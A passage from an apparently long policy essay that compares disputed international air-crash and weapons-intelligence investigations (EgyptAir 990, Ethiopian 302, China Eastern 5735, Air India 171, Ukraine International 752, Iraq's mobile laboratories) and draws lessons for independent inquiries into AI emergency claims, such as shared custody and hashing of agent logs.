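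At 01:48 the captain left for the toilet. The relief first officer then said quietly in Arabic, "I rely on God." At 01:49:45 the autopilot disconnected. No warning tone sounded, which suggests a pilot disconnected it by hand, and the Egyptians agreed this was likely. The aircraft stayed almost level for eight seconds. The throttles then moved back to idle, and a second later the elevators (the hinged tail surfaces that pitch an aircraft up or down) moved sharply to push the nose down.

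The relief first officer repeated the phrase during the dive, eleven times in all. The captain was back by 01:50:06, asking what was happening. Nine seconds later the elevators began to move the other way and the descent slowed. At 01:50:21 the elevators split, with the left one moving to raise the nose and the right one to lower it. Within two seconds the engines' fuel switches had moved to cut-off. The captain asked whether the relief first officer had shut the engines, and then said "Pull with me" several times. The recorders stopped when the engines no longer supplied electricity. Radar showed the aircraft climbed back to about 25,000 feet before it fell into the sea.

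The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs took EgyptAir 990 out of normal flight, but it could not determine his reason. Egyptian investigators called the failure of two of the actuators that move the right elevator a plausible cause, but conceded that they could not confirm it.

The journalist Learmount compared the two reports for *Flight International*. Their authors agreed about the aircraft's path but about little else.

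| What the recorders captured | NTSB's reading | Egyptian reading |
|---|---|---|
| "I rely on God", eleven times | Part of the case against the relief first officer | An everyday phrase for asking God's help with a task |
| Small differences between the two elevators | Normal, since earlier flights showed them too | Possible sign of a fault |
| Elevators moving in opposite directions | The captain was pulling up and the relief first officer was not | The right elevator may have broken away near the speed of sound |
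| Captain's words about the engines | Surprise that someone had shut them | An order, which the relief first officer acknowledged |

#### The case for a failed actuator

The Egyptian team had some physical evidence. Salvage crews recovered parts of the right elevator's controls, including two cranks with sheared rivets and an actuator with a sheared pin inside. The team believed the actuator's damage dated from before the impact and was consistent with a jammed valve. They also listed elevator malfunctions on 767s flown by other airlines, including two incidents on one United Airlines aircraft in the 1990s. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault before the impact. The sheared pin is hard to interpret because the impact could also have broken it.

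Simulator tests did not settle the argument. The NTSB chose four possible failures of the elevator system, out of 18 the Egyptians had listed, and ran them in a 767 engineering simulator. The Egyptians also objected that many of the tests went beyond what the simulator could represent. That objection is reasonable for the later part of the dive, when the aircraft reached 99% of the speed of sound, against a permitted maximum of 86%. It is weaker for the first moments, when the aircraft was still cruising normally.

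#### What the timing shows

The order of events favours the NTSB. A jammed elevator actuator would not by itself pull back the throttles or cut off the fuel. Yet the throttles moved to idle a second before the nose went down, and a pilot has to lift each spring-held fuel switch out of a notch before it will move.

The captain said "shut the engines" about six seconds after the switches had moved, so the relief first officer cannot have been obeying that order when they moved. The Egyptians fairly pointed out that the recording contains no quarrel or sound of a struggle. They also noted that someone seems to have kept the wings level during the dive. Both facts count against a fight in the cockpit, but neither explains why the throttles moved.

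The NTSB's finding is therefore the better supported of the two, if read as narrowly as the board wrote it. The Egyptians mostly argued against a broader claim, that the relief first officer had crashed the aircraft deliberately, but the NTSB had not determined his motive. They cited a psychiatrist's evaluation and said that nothing in the NTSB's 1,665-page public file supported the broader claim.

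One Egyptian theory, that the relief first officer may have dived to avoid hitting an unidentified object, would fit the NTSB's finding. The Egyptians said they could not test this because the United States refused to release radar calibration and test data. Releasing the data might have ended their suspicion. The refusal also shows the limits of delegation, because Egypt could ask for evidence held by another state but could not demand it.

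#### What each side stood to lose

A defect in the elevator controls would have reflected badly on Boeing and on the FAA, the American aviation regulator, both of which were parties to the NTSB's investigation. The NTSB is independent of them, but it is an agency of Boeing's home country and would have had to tell airlines around the world that a widely used American aircraft could go into a dive without pilot input.

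The Egyptians had a more direct conflict of interest. The authority that wrote their report also regulated EgyptAir, and the airline supplied it with a technical adviser. A finding against the pilot would have reflected badly on both. American law lowered the stakes a little by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but it could not protect anyone's reputation.

#### What two reports achieved

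The NTSB adopted its report on 13 March 2002, almost two and a half years after the crash, and attached Egypt's comments on the draft. The Egyptian team also wrote its own analysis of about 200 pages, taking many of its facts from the NTSB's public file.

An engineer could use the two reports to find exactly where the investigators disagreed and which tests nobody had run. But publishing them persuaded neither government. Learmount concluded that the investigation had failed to settle the questions about the accident. Annex 13 lets states record a disagreement, but it does not provide for a third body to decide who is right.

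### Ethiopian 302: what all the investigators accepted

The parties to the second dispute agreed on much more at the start. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 bound for Nairobi, crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia led the inquiry through its Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), which answers to the transport ministry. The NTSB took part because the aircraft was American-made.

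The bureau had the recorders read at the laboratory of the BEA, the French air-accident agency. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes how Ethiopian officials travelled with the recorders and kept custody of them. French specialists extracted the data under the direct supervision of the Ethiopian investigator in charge. The NTSB observed both readings, and Boeing and the FAA took part in reading the flight data.

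With so many parties present, nobody could easily have altered the flight data unnoticed, and the later disputes were about what the data meant. An AI inquiry could get the same protection by having the developer, the victim and a foreign institute present when someone copies an agent's logs. METR and Redwood had no such assurance in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI made the copies itself.

The flight data showed that the left sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft meets the air went wrong just after take-off. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right sensor's never went above about 15. A stick shaker then vibrated the captain's controls to warn of a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the angle is too steep.

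The false reading also reached MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing added to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushes the nose down when a reading indicates that the angle is too steep, and on this aircraft it used only one sensor. It first activated at 05:40:00, as soon as the wing flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off, and moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser for nine seconds. After the captain corrected slightly, it activated again.

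The pilots then followed the emergency procedure and switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. This stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and the first officer could not turn the manual wheel meant to correct it. Both pilots had to pull hard to keep the nose up. Shortly before the crash, the electric motor was working again, and MCAS activated for the last time. The aircraft went into a dive from which the pilots did not recover.

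Ethiopian, American and French investigators agreed that a false reading had made MCAS push the nose of Flight 302 down repeatedly. The NTSB had criticised the American side early on, in September 2019, when it made seven safety recommendations to the FAA and noted that the pilots of Flight 302 and the earlier Lion Air 610 had not reacted as Boeing's safety analysis assumed.

### Whether the crew's actions were a cause

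The EAIB named MCAS and the false sensor reading the only probable cause. It also listed ten contributing factors, all about Boeing or its software. The NTSB and the BEA wanted the report to examine the crew and the airline as well.

The French investigators focused on the minute or so before MCAS first activated. When the stick shaker goes off, pilots are supposed to disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. The captain instead tried to engage the autopilot, succeeding on the third attempt, and left on the autothrottle, which stuck at take-off power. The aircraft later exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots, and neither pilot reduced power.

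According to the BEA, excess speed and insufficient use of the electric motor together made the forces on the controls unmanageable. It thought that stress and poor communication contributed, and that the first officer, who had only 300 hours of flight experience, seemed overwhelmed. The BEA also criticised the airline for sending its pilots information about MCAS through an electronic system called Logipad without checking that they had understood it.

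*Aviation Week* reported in *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* that, in the NTSB's view, a crew that followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft despite MCAS. The board wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its pilots for such an event.

#### The Ethiopian explanation

Ethiopia's EAIB did address what the crew did in its final report, although Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* said it had not. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces a long passage about the crew's actions. The bureau accepted that the captain's use of the autopilot broke the stall procedure, but it looked for the reasons in Boeing's manuals and design.

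It suggested that the captain had misread Boeing's bulletin about MCAS. The bulletin described a sensor failure "that occurs during manual flight only", so he may have thought turning on the autopilot would end the problem. Boeing's training guide also recommended maximum use of automatic flight in an emergency. His display was contradictory, with coloured bands indicating a dangerously low speed beside a speed reading that kept rising. No alarm alerted the pilots that the autothrottle had stuck, and no manual covered this possibility.

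The BEA and the EAIB drew different conclusions from the same simulator sessions. Pilots in those sessions found it instinctive to keep running the electric motor until the controls felt lighter, but recognised that they rarely need to hold the switch that long in normal flight. The BEA cited the sessions to show that the captain had used the motor too little. The EAIB stressed that such long inputs are rarely needed in normal flight, and attributed the captain's first correction of only two seconds to habit.

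The EAIB also tested the manual wheel at 340 and 220 knots, with the stabiliser set as it had been on the flight. The wheel was extremely hard to turn at both speeds and would have needed about 40 turns, so slowing down might have helped the pilots less than the BEA implied. The test did not address the BEA's other point, that the captain could have used the electric motor for longer before switching it off.

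The two sides disagreed less than headlines about pilot error suggested. The Ethiopians explained why capable pilots might make these mistakes, while the Americans and French wanted the mistakes listed among the causes so that airlines would train pilots to avoid them. Both help prevent accidents, and a single report could have included both. Omitting the airline's training is harder to defend, because the airline could have improved it whatever Boeing did to the software.

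### What broke the sensor

The dispute over the sensor was more clearly about facts. In its final report, the EAIB blamed the false readings on electrical faults that had existed since Boeing built the aircraft, which it argued had disabled the sensor's heater. The NTSB (2023) called this unsupported by evidence. It found that the sensor's vane, the part that turns in the airflow, had come off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird.

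The evidence for an impact is good. According to the BEA, the sensor's manufacturer used wind-tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis of how the part could break, and concluded that only an impact could explain the data. Such an impact would have broken the heater's wires as well as the vane. That fits the flight data, in which the reading went wrong first and an anti-ice warning followed about four seconds later. Investigators presented these results to the EAIB in Addis Ababa in September 2019, but the EAIB did not include them in its final report more than three years later.

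The EAIB recorded that airport staff had found no dead bird, but this is weak evidence because searchers could easily miss the remains of a small bird. A better reason for caution about the tests is that the manufacturer had an interest in showing that its sensor had not failed by itself. If the NTSB relied on the same tests as the BEA, their agreement also counts for less than two separate examinations would. Even so, the EAIB needed to say what was wrong with the tests, and leaving them out gave readers no chance to judge.

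Whether a bird strike or faulty wiring disabled the sensor makes little difference to the case against MCAS, because a system that can push an aircraft into a dive should not depend on one sensor. The cause does affect the remedy, since an electrical fault dating from production would be a reason to inspect other aircraft from the same factory.

The EAIB and the NTSB also disagreed about what pilots knew about MCAS. The EAIB faulted Boeing for not describing the software in its training or its manual. The NTSB called the finding about documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Both points have some merit, since *Aviation Week* noted that regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training.

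### How the comments went missing

The NTSB and the BEA received the EAIB's draft report in early 2021 and asked for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. In a statement quoted in AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*, the BEA said the exchanges had not produced satisfactory changes. The NTSB reviewed a revised draft, found that it still did not answer the objections, and submitted longer comments in March 2022. Both agencies asked the EAIB to append their comments if it would not accept them.

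The final report, dated 23 December 2022, did neither. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the report had only two links where the comments should have been, both to the agencies' outdated comments on the first draft. The EAIB had also added material that the NTSB had never seen and so could not comment on.

The NTSB (2022) published its full comments on its website on 27 December, the day it received the report, and called this an "unusual step". The BEA followed in the first week of January. On 24 January the NTSB released further comments, which dealt with the electrical theory.

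The EAIB did not append the agencies' dissent to its report, even though Annex 13 required it to, but the agencies could publish the dissent themselves because they had their own websites and answered to other governments. An academic lab or small institute with a seat in an AI inquiry might find it harder to publish a dissent, especially if it had signed a confidentiality agreement with the lead investigator.

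### Manufacturers' states and airlines' states

The NTSB is a respected body with a long record, but it cannot be assumed to be neutral in either case because it comes from the country that builds Boeing aircraft. In the Ethiopian case, each of its main objections shifted some responsibility from Boeing to the pilots, the airline or a bird. Its best defence is that it had criticised the assumptions behind the MAX in 2019 and never withdrew its agreement that MCAS helped to cause the crash.

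The EAIB was more exposed to capture. A minister had set up the investigation by decree, and the national airline and its regulator both served as technical advisers. Africanews (2022) reported that the chief investigator and the transport minister both pointed to Boeing's system when the final report came out. These facts make it harder to dismiss the omission of the airline's training as an oversight, though they don't prove that anyone changed a finding to protect the airline.

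The BEA's position is the most informative because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, so French investigators had no obvious commercial reason to defend an American aircraft. Their support for the NTSB on the crew and the sensor is stronger evidence than a second American opinion would have been. In an AI inquiry, the equivalent would be an institute from a country whose own developers competed with the one under investigation. The institute would have reasons to be harsh, so a finding in that developer's favour would be persuasive.

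### Whether the public was better informed

Dissent improved the record most in the Ethiopian case. Without it, outsiders would not have learned about the tests on the sensor or had such a full account of the airline's training methods. The BEA also disclosed that the EAIB had removed parts of the cockpit transcript that showed the first officer's difficulties. AeroInside had described the published transcript as apparently complete, and outsiders had no way to tell that it wasn't. The BEA could identify the cuts because it had read the original recording.

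A lay reader could probably have judged the dispute about the sensor, because one side cited specific tests that the other had left out. But the reader would have had to read the comments on the American and French websites, since the official report did not indicate what was missing. The argument about the crew was harder to follow, and a reader who relied on the news might not have known that the Ethiopians had a reply.

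EgyptAir 990 was harder still. The NTSB supported its conclusion with 118 points and the Egyptians supported theirs with 22, many of them about hydraulics. Even specialists could make mistakes. Learmount wrote that an unidentified voice in the cockpit had said "control it" in Arabic, although both official reports describe the sounds as not Arabic. In the group that listened to the recording, four Arabic speakers thought they heard something like "control it", one English speaker heard something like "hydraulic", and five others could not make out the words.

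The two sides would have helped the public most by publishing a short joint statement of what they both accepted, followed by each disputed point and the evidence that could settle it. For EgyptAir 990, readers would have learned that both sides thought a pilot had probably disconnected the autopilot by hand, and that the radar data was still secret.

Neither dispute was settled in time to guide an emergency decision. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months after the Ethiopian crash. The aircraft had been flying again for about two years when the EAIB published its final report.

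## China Eastern 5735, Air India 171 and Ukraine International 752: one authority in sole charge

After the EgyptAir and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, readers could compare two accounts because investigators from more than one country had studied the recorders and published their conclusions. This check fails if nobody publishes a report, or if the lead investigator alone holds the evidence that would settle the matter. China has published no final report on China Eastern flight 5735, which crashed in 2022. India's investigation bureau has argued in court that no other body may investigate the crash of Air India flight 171 in 2025. Iran led the inquiry into Ukraine International flight 752 after its own forces shot the aircraft down in 2020.

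### China's silence on flight 5735

On 21 March 2022, China Eastern 5735, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou, went into a steep dive from its cruising altitude of 29,000 feet and hit a mountainside, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), which also regulates the country's airlines, took charge of the investigation, and the NTSB joined because the aircraft was American-made. Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* recounts that the CAAC had trouble reading the badly damaged recorders, so Chinese and American engineers worked on them together in Beijing and Washington.

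In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the investigation, reported that someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into its dive. Regan reports in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* that the CAAC has denied the crash was intentional. In its last update, in March 2024, the CAAC reported no problem with the aircraft, the crew or the weather and gave no cause. In May 2025 it refused a Chinese citizen's request for a progress report, citing risks to "national security and social stability". For four years the public had no data to test either the leak or the denial.

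*Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) explains that Annex 13's duty to publish a final report is a binding standard, with a target of twelve months, and that a state that misses the target must publish regular interim statements. The CAAC published no interim statements in 2025 or 2026. Other states fail to publish too, and Stovold and colleagues cite airline-industry figures showing that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a published final report.

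The evidence came out in the United States instead. In January 2026 a Chinese citizen asked the NTSB for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. At the end of April the board sent its report on the recorders, dated 1 July 2022, and on 1 May it published the report.

### What the flight data show

The flight data recorder on China Eastern 5735 captured both fuel switches moving from "run" to "cutoff" during normal cruise, before the engines slowed down. The order matters because pilots may also move the switches to cutoff when trying to restart engines that have already failed. The switches, like those on EgyptAir 990, are hard to move by accident. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash.

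The autopilot also disengaged. Graphs in the NTSB's report show the control columns moving forward, which lowers the nose, while the control wheels, which bank the aircraft, swing from side to side. Fear of Landing points out that the nose-down commands appear only in the graphs and not in the report's text. The report describes what was on the recorders and how NTSB engineers recovered it, but gives no probable cause.

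The data do not show who moved the switches, or why. Three pilots were in the cockpit, and the captain's and first officer's wheels are linked, so a recording of the wheels' movement does not show who was turning them. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, thinks the back-and-forth movement suggests that two people were fighting over the controls. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the New York Times that this evidence was not "totally conclusive" (The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the article as *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*). One pilot struggling to stop a violent roll might also have turned the wheel back and forth.

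The record is also incomplete. The flight data recorder had no battery, so it stopped recording at about 26,000 feet, less than half a minute after the switches moved, although the descent lasted about three minutes. One of its memory chips was beyond recovery, and View from the Wing, a travel blog, reports that engineers validated only about 150 of roughly 1,000 types of measurement.

Even so, the data are strong evidence that somebody in the cockpit shut down the engines. The CAAC's statement that it found no fault in the aircraft fits this. Its denial that the crash was intentional is now much harder to believe, but only the cockpit audio could come close to settling whether it was.

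### The audio that only China holds

The cockpit voice recorder had a battery that could run it for at least ten minutes after the engines stopped, so it probably recorded the whole dive. American engineers straightened its bent connector pins under a microscope and recovered all four channels at a quality they rated excellent. The audio may show whether anyone objected when the switches moved, and whether one pilot was trying to stop another.

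The NTSB gave the audio files to the CAAC and kept no copy, which Fear of Landing describes as normal practice. It kept its working files of the flight data because it expected to need them when it helped the CAAC with the final report. The same laboratory had recovered both the audio and the flight data, but four years later it could release only the flight data.

A retained copy would have been a safeguard against a false or selective transcript. The public still would not have heard the pilots, because the NTSB does not release cockpit audio even from its own investigations, partly to protect the dead and their families. French investigators noticed cuts in the Ethiopian transcript because they had read the original recording. Without a retained copy of the audio from flight 5735, nobody can replace the files if the CAAC loses them, and if it publishes a transcript with a sentence missing,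 the engineers who heard the audio in 2022 will have only their memories to check it against.

Investigators could detect tampering without copying anything private. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from any file, and the code will almost certainly change if someone alters even one second of a recording. Each participating state could keep the hash and later ask the lead investigator to show that the file still matched it. Investigators of an AI emergency claim could do the same with an agent's logs, which might contain trade secrets that a developer would not let a foreign institute copy. But a hash cannot restore a destroyed file or force anyone to produce a file they are withholding. To guard against those risks, a second body needs a full copy, which it could keep sealed until a court or an agreed panel orders it opened.

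#### A time limit on secrecy

The NTSB had the flight data for nearly four years before the public saw it. American law normally bars the agency from releasing its records of a foreign investigation until the lead state publishes a final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. Another state can therefore delay an American disclosure, but not indefinitely. Demaneuf pointed out this limit in *China Eastern Airlines Flight MU5735*, a thread about the files.

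The limit on flight 5735 expired in March 2024, but the recorder report stayed unpublished until someone asked for it two years later. According to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, the NTSB then released 1,959 of the 2,818 relevant pages it found. The same site reports that Chinese platforms began deleting posts about the documents within about a day, so the people most interested in them may have had trouble getting access.

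A law on AI emergencies could require participating institutes to publish their records by a fixed deadline, without waiting for a request. The deadline would have to be within days or weeks, since emergency powers can do most of their damage within two years. Each institute's government would also have to allow publication, and the halt on CAISI's reports shows that a government may not.

### The case for a second inquiry into Air India 171

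Air India 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed into a medical college hostel less than a minute after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. A month later, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), part of India's civil aviation ministry, published a preliminary report. It found that the fuel switches had again moved from "run" to "cutoff", this time just after take-off, but did not establish why.

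The preliminary report paraphrased one exchange from the cockpit recording. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. This gave the public a reason to suspect a pilot, but they could not check the suspicion because the bureau did not identify the speakers or publish a transcript.

Pushkar Raj Sabharwal, the captain's 91-year-old father, and the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the Supreme Court for a new inquiry under a retired Supreme Court judge. A charity called the Safety Matters Foundation and a law student filed separate petitions. Roy reports in *Air India crash probe nearing completion* that the petitioners argued the preliminary report had focused on the pilots without conclusive evidence, and that a biased or incomplete inquiry would put future passengers at risk.

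They also challenged the bureau's independence. According to Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash*, their lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, told the court that three of the five investigators came from India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation. If poor supervision of the airline or a missed warning about the 787 had contributed to the crash, those three would be investigating their own employer. The government replied that the inquiry was not internal to the regulator and included experts from countries whose citizens had died.

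The petitioners' other main concern was access to the cockpit recording. They argued that nobody could trust the investigation unless someone independent heard the recording. The demand is reasonable, because the bureau chose which exchange to disclose. But the petitioners have interests too. A father wants to clear his son's name, and a pilots' federation would prefer a mechanical cause to pilot suicide. Their proposal to put a judge in charge partly addresses this problem, because they would not nominate the judge.

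### "A complete code"

In July 2026 the AAIB asked the court to reject a parallel inquiry. In an affidavit quoted in Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct*, the bureau argued that the Chicago Convention, Annex 13, India's 2024 aviation statute and its 2025 investigation rules together form a "complete code" that gives investigative authority "primarily and exclusively" to the bureau. On this argument, the code has no gap that would allow a court to create another investigator.

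The bureau cited a rule against disclosing the cockpit recording to the public and called it an absolute prohibition. According to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026), the bureau read the ban as also covering any external committee. If the court accepts that reading, even a retired judge sworn to secrecy could not listen to the recording.

Having a single investigator has practical advantages. There is only one wreck, and some tests destroy the part they examine. Witnesses may speak less freely if a second body can use their words against them, and pilots accept cockpit recorders partly because the law keeps the audio private. A second team with its own experts and lawyers could slow the first and make its evidence less reliable.

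The treaty supports the bureau's claim to sole authority less strongly than the bureau suggests. Annex 13 decides which state leads the safety investigation, but it also requires that investigation to be separate from any judicial proceedings to assign blame, which implies that other inquiries may exist. Indian statute may be stricter, and the Supreme Court will have to interpret it. The need to keep cockpit audio from the public also doesn't explain why one additional expert could not hear it in private.

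The same argument could easily reappear in an AI emergency. If a law created an official verifier to speed up the response, the government might later cite that law to claim that nobody else had a right to the logs. Legislators who also want other verifiers would have to give them access in the same law.

### The Supreme Court waits

On 28 July the court decided to wait for the final report before considering whether an independent body or a Court of Inquiry, a formal public investigation, should follow. Mohanty (2026) reported in *Final Ahmedabad crash probe report to be submitted in October* that the government promised to file a draft with the judges in a sealed envelope in the first week of October. The court's decision means that, for now, it has not accepted that the law rules out another inquiry.

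Outsiders gained some influence in the meantime. The government told the court that investigators had run four simulations requested by a petitioner. It also agreed that the pilots' federation could submit material to the bureau. *Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reported that the federation wanted the bureau to consider an American firm's findings. But the bureau would decide whether that material deserved an answer, and because the draft was sealed, the petitioners would be unable to contest its reasoning before it became final.

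According to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026), the solicitor general, who represents the government, told the court on 18 November that the investigation was at the "fag end" and asked for two to three more weeks. The judges agreed and postponed the case until early December. The report was still unpublished almost 18 months after the crash.

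The latest delay may have an innocent explanation. IANS's *Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026) quotes the government as saying in June that the report would have to go through international consultation. If the bureau sent its draft to other states in early October, their 60 days to comment would end in early December. The NTSB has also taken part in this investigation, so under the two-year rule its records should become available in June 2027 even if India has published nothing.

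The court's approach avoids a struggle over the wreckage and would give a second inquiry a finished report to test. But the petitioners have to wait for a bureau whose independence they dispute, while memories fade and the bureau keeps the recordings.

### Iran's inquiry into its own missile strike

Ukraine International 752 took off from Tehran early on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops. Iran's Revolutionary Guards hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied this for three days before admitting it. Under Annex 13, Iran then led the safety investigation. The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims objects that this put those responsible for the deaths in charge of the inquiry.

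Iran's civil aviation investigators published their final report in March 2021 and blamed mistakes by a mobile air-defence unit. Its crew had moved the missile launcher and failed to realign it, so the system showed the airliner approaching from the wrong direction. The operator mistook the airliner for a threat, could not get a message through to his commanders and fired without permission.

Dozens of Canadian citizens had died, so the Canadian government appointed its own forensic team. The team could not examine the wreckage, visit the crash site or interview Iranian witnesses, so it relied on intelligence and what others had made public. In June 2021 the team reported finding no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner. But it placed responsibility well above the operator, on the officials who had kept the airspace open to civilian flights while expecting an American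 attack, and on a military command that had allowed such mistakes to happen. It also criticised Iran for not publishing evidence to support its account.

The two reports agree that Iranian missiles destroyed the aircraft and that the missile crew had misidentified it. Canada's finding of no evidence of premeditation is particularly persuasive because a harsher finding would have helped its government's case against Iran. The reports disagree mainly about how far up the chain of command responsibility went.

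Canada's team could show what Iran had left unexplained, but it could hardly test Iran's claim that the missile launcher was misaligned. That would have required access to the launcher's data, the unit's messages and the people who gave the orders, all of which the Revolutionary Guards controlled. Investigators read the aircraft's recorders in Paris with several countries present, but those recorders could not capture what had happened in the missile unit. Likewise, outsiders in an AI inquiry might receive a perfect copy of an agent's logs and still not know whether an official had ordered the attack.

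### What Amendment 20 changes

Canada took the problem to ICAO's assembly in 2022, in a paper co-sponsored by European countries and several others. Without naming Iran, Canada argued that a state involved in shooting down an aircraft has a conflict of interest if it also leads the inquiry. Such a state may be tempted to mishandle evidence, cause delays or override its investigators' independence. Even if it behaves well, other countries may distrust its safety recommendations and ignore them.

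ICAO's governing council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026, and the changes apply from 23 November 2028. ICAO said they would keep conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations. The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims welcomed the changes and published a letter in which Canada's transport minister credited the families' campaign.

The amendment is more modest than the announcement suggests. Annex 13's standards bind every state that has not formally notified ICAO of a difference. Recommended practices are advisory, notes explain the standards without adding to them, and attachments offer guidance. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the draft that went to ICAO's council and shows which of these categories each change falls into.

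| Subject | What Amendment 20 adds | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing and publishing an inquiry | A note that these duties continue after an unlawful act | Explains a duty that already binds states |
| Delegation to another state or a regional body | Encouragement when the lead state has a conflict of interest | Guidance |
| Observers from ICAO or other states | Encouragement to invite them | Guidance |
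| Investigators' access to evidence | Deletion of the word "available", which some might read as a limit | Changes the wording of the annex itself |

States could already delegate an investigation, as Egypt did after EgyptAir 990. The amendment added advice to do so when they have a conflict of interest. Stovold and colleagues call delegation under the amendment a "legitimate and necessary tool", but "necessary" is too strong because a state may still refuse. They note that the amendment introduces no sanctions. In May 2026 ICAO had not yet published a consolidated annex with the new wording, so their analysis relied on descriptions from ICAO and the EU.

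The change on evidence is the strongest. ICAO says it requires that investigation authorities have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. This should help an investigator whose own police or army is withholding a recording, but it does little for a foreign team such as Canada's or for the petitioners in India, because the access goes to the authority running the investigation.

### Whether the repair would work

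The amendment would help a state that wants the world to believe its findings. Ukraine delegated the investigation of Malaysia Airlines flight 17, shot down over its territory in 2014, to the Netherlands, and the Dutch finding carried more weight than a Ukrainian one would have. Under the new guidance, a government in that position can delegate an inquiry without seeming to admit guilt, and a government that keeps the inquiry will have to explain why it ignored the advice.

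The amendment would do much less about a state with something to hide. The state that shot down the aircraft would still decide whether it had a conflict of interest, whether to delegate and whom to invite. Iran could have followed every binding part of the amendment and still led the investigation of flight 752. China is already failing to meet a binding duty to publish, so a clearer statement of that duty may not change its behaviour. Canada's 2022 paper cited ICAO audit data showing that states' average implementation of the rules was lowest in accident investigation, at 57%.

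India could adopt a compromise based on the guidance on observers. The AAIB would remain in sole charge while observers from ICAO or another state watched its work and heard the cockpit recording. Annex 13's own guidance recommends this, so the bureau could hardly claim that it conflicts with the annex, although Indian law might need to change before the observers could hear the audio. The observers would also need a right to publish their findings.

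A stronger rule would take the choice away from the state with the conflict of interest. If a state's forces had destroyed an aircraft, leadership of the investigation could pass automatically to the state that registered the aircraft or to a panel chosen by ICAO. A government could still refuse to let the investigators enter the country or see its military records, and it might reject the rule in the first place. In its paper, Canada accepted national sovereignty as a fundamental principle and left the state where the crash happened to deal with its own conflict of interest.

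A legislature can bind its own government more easily than ICAO can bind Iran. An AI emergency law could therefore name a substitute lead investigator in advance for any case in which the government operates the AI system or is asking for the emergency powers. The law could also make those powers lapse if the government refuses to let that investigator see the evidence.

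## Weapons claims in Iraq and Syria

Unlike air-crash investigators, who usually report long after any urgent decision, weapons inspectors may have to report while governments are deciding whether to attack. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American and British intelligence agencies confirmed a threat that did not exist, while UN inspectors in Iraq reported that they could not find it. The two countries invaded anyway, and Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by Sir John Chilcot, concluded that military action had not been a last resort. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response to a chemical attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors reached the buildings where people had died a week after the bombing.

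### One informant behind the biological-weapons claim

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view of Iraq in a National Intelligence Estimate. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and they believed it could make more in mobile laboratories. Earlier estimates had said only that Iraq could have such weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no mobile laboratories.

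The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published its *Case Study* in 2005. The study traces the mistake largely to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence, which the commission calls only a foreign service, questioned him but would not let American officers do so. It passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports from him to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

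The estimate attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but the three others had each supplied only one report on the subject. One was another asylum seeker, who took back his story in October 2003. A second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The DIA warned in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report, and analysts began to use it again in July. The third described fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars.

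Several bodies handled Curveball's story, but none established whether he had seen what he described. DIA officers saw their job as passing on his reports and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. CIA analysts checked that his account was technically plausible, and contractors who copied his design found that it worked. This showed that someone could build a mobile laboratory, but not that Iraq had one. The estimate then called him "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his story was plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

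At a meeting in 2001, all the intelligence services present judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable, but the agreement of foreign services added little because they were all judging the same man's account. The apparent confirmation after the invasion also depended on him. When American troops found two suspicious trailers in 2003, intelligence officers showed him photographs, and he picked out parts that he said matched the laboratories he had described. The trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

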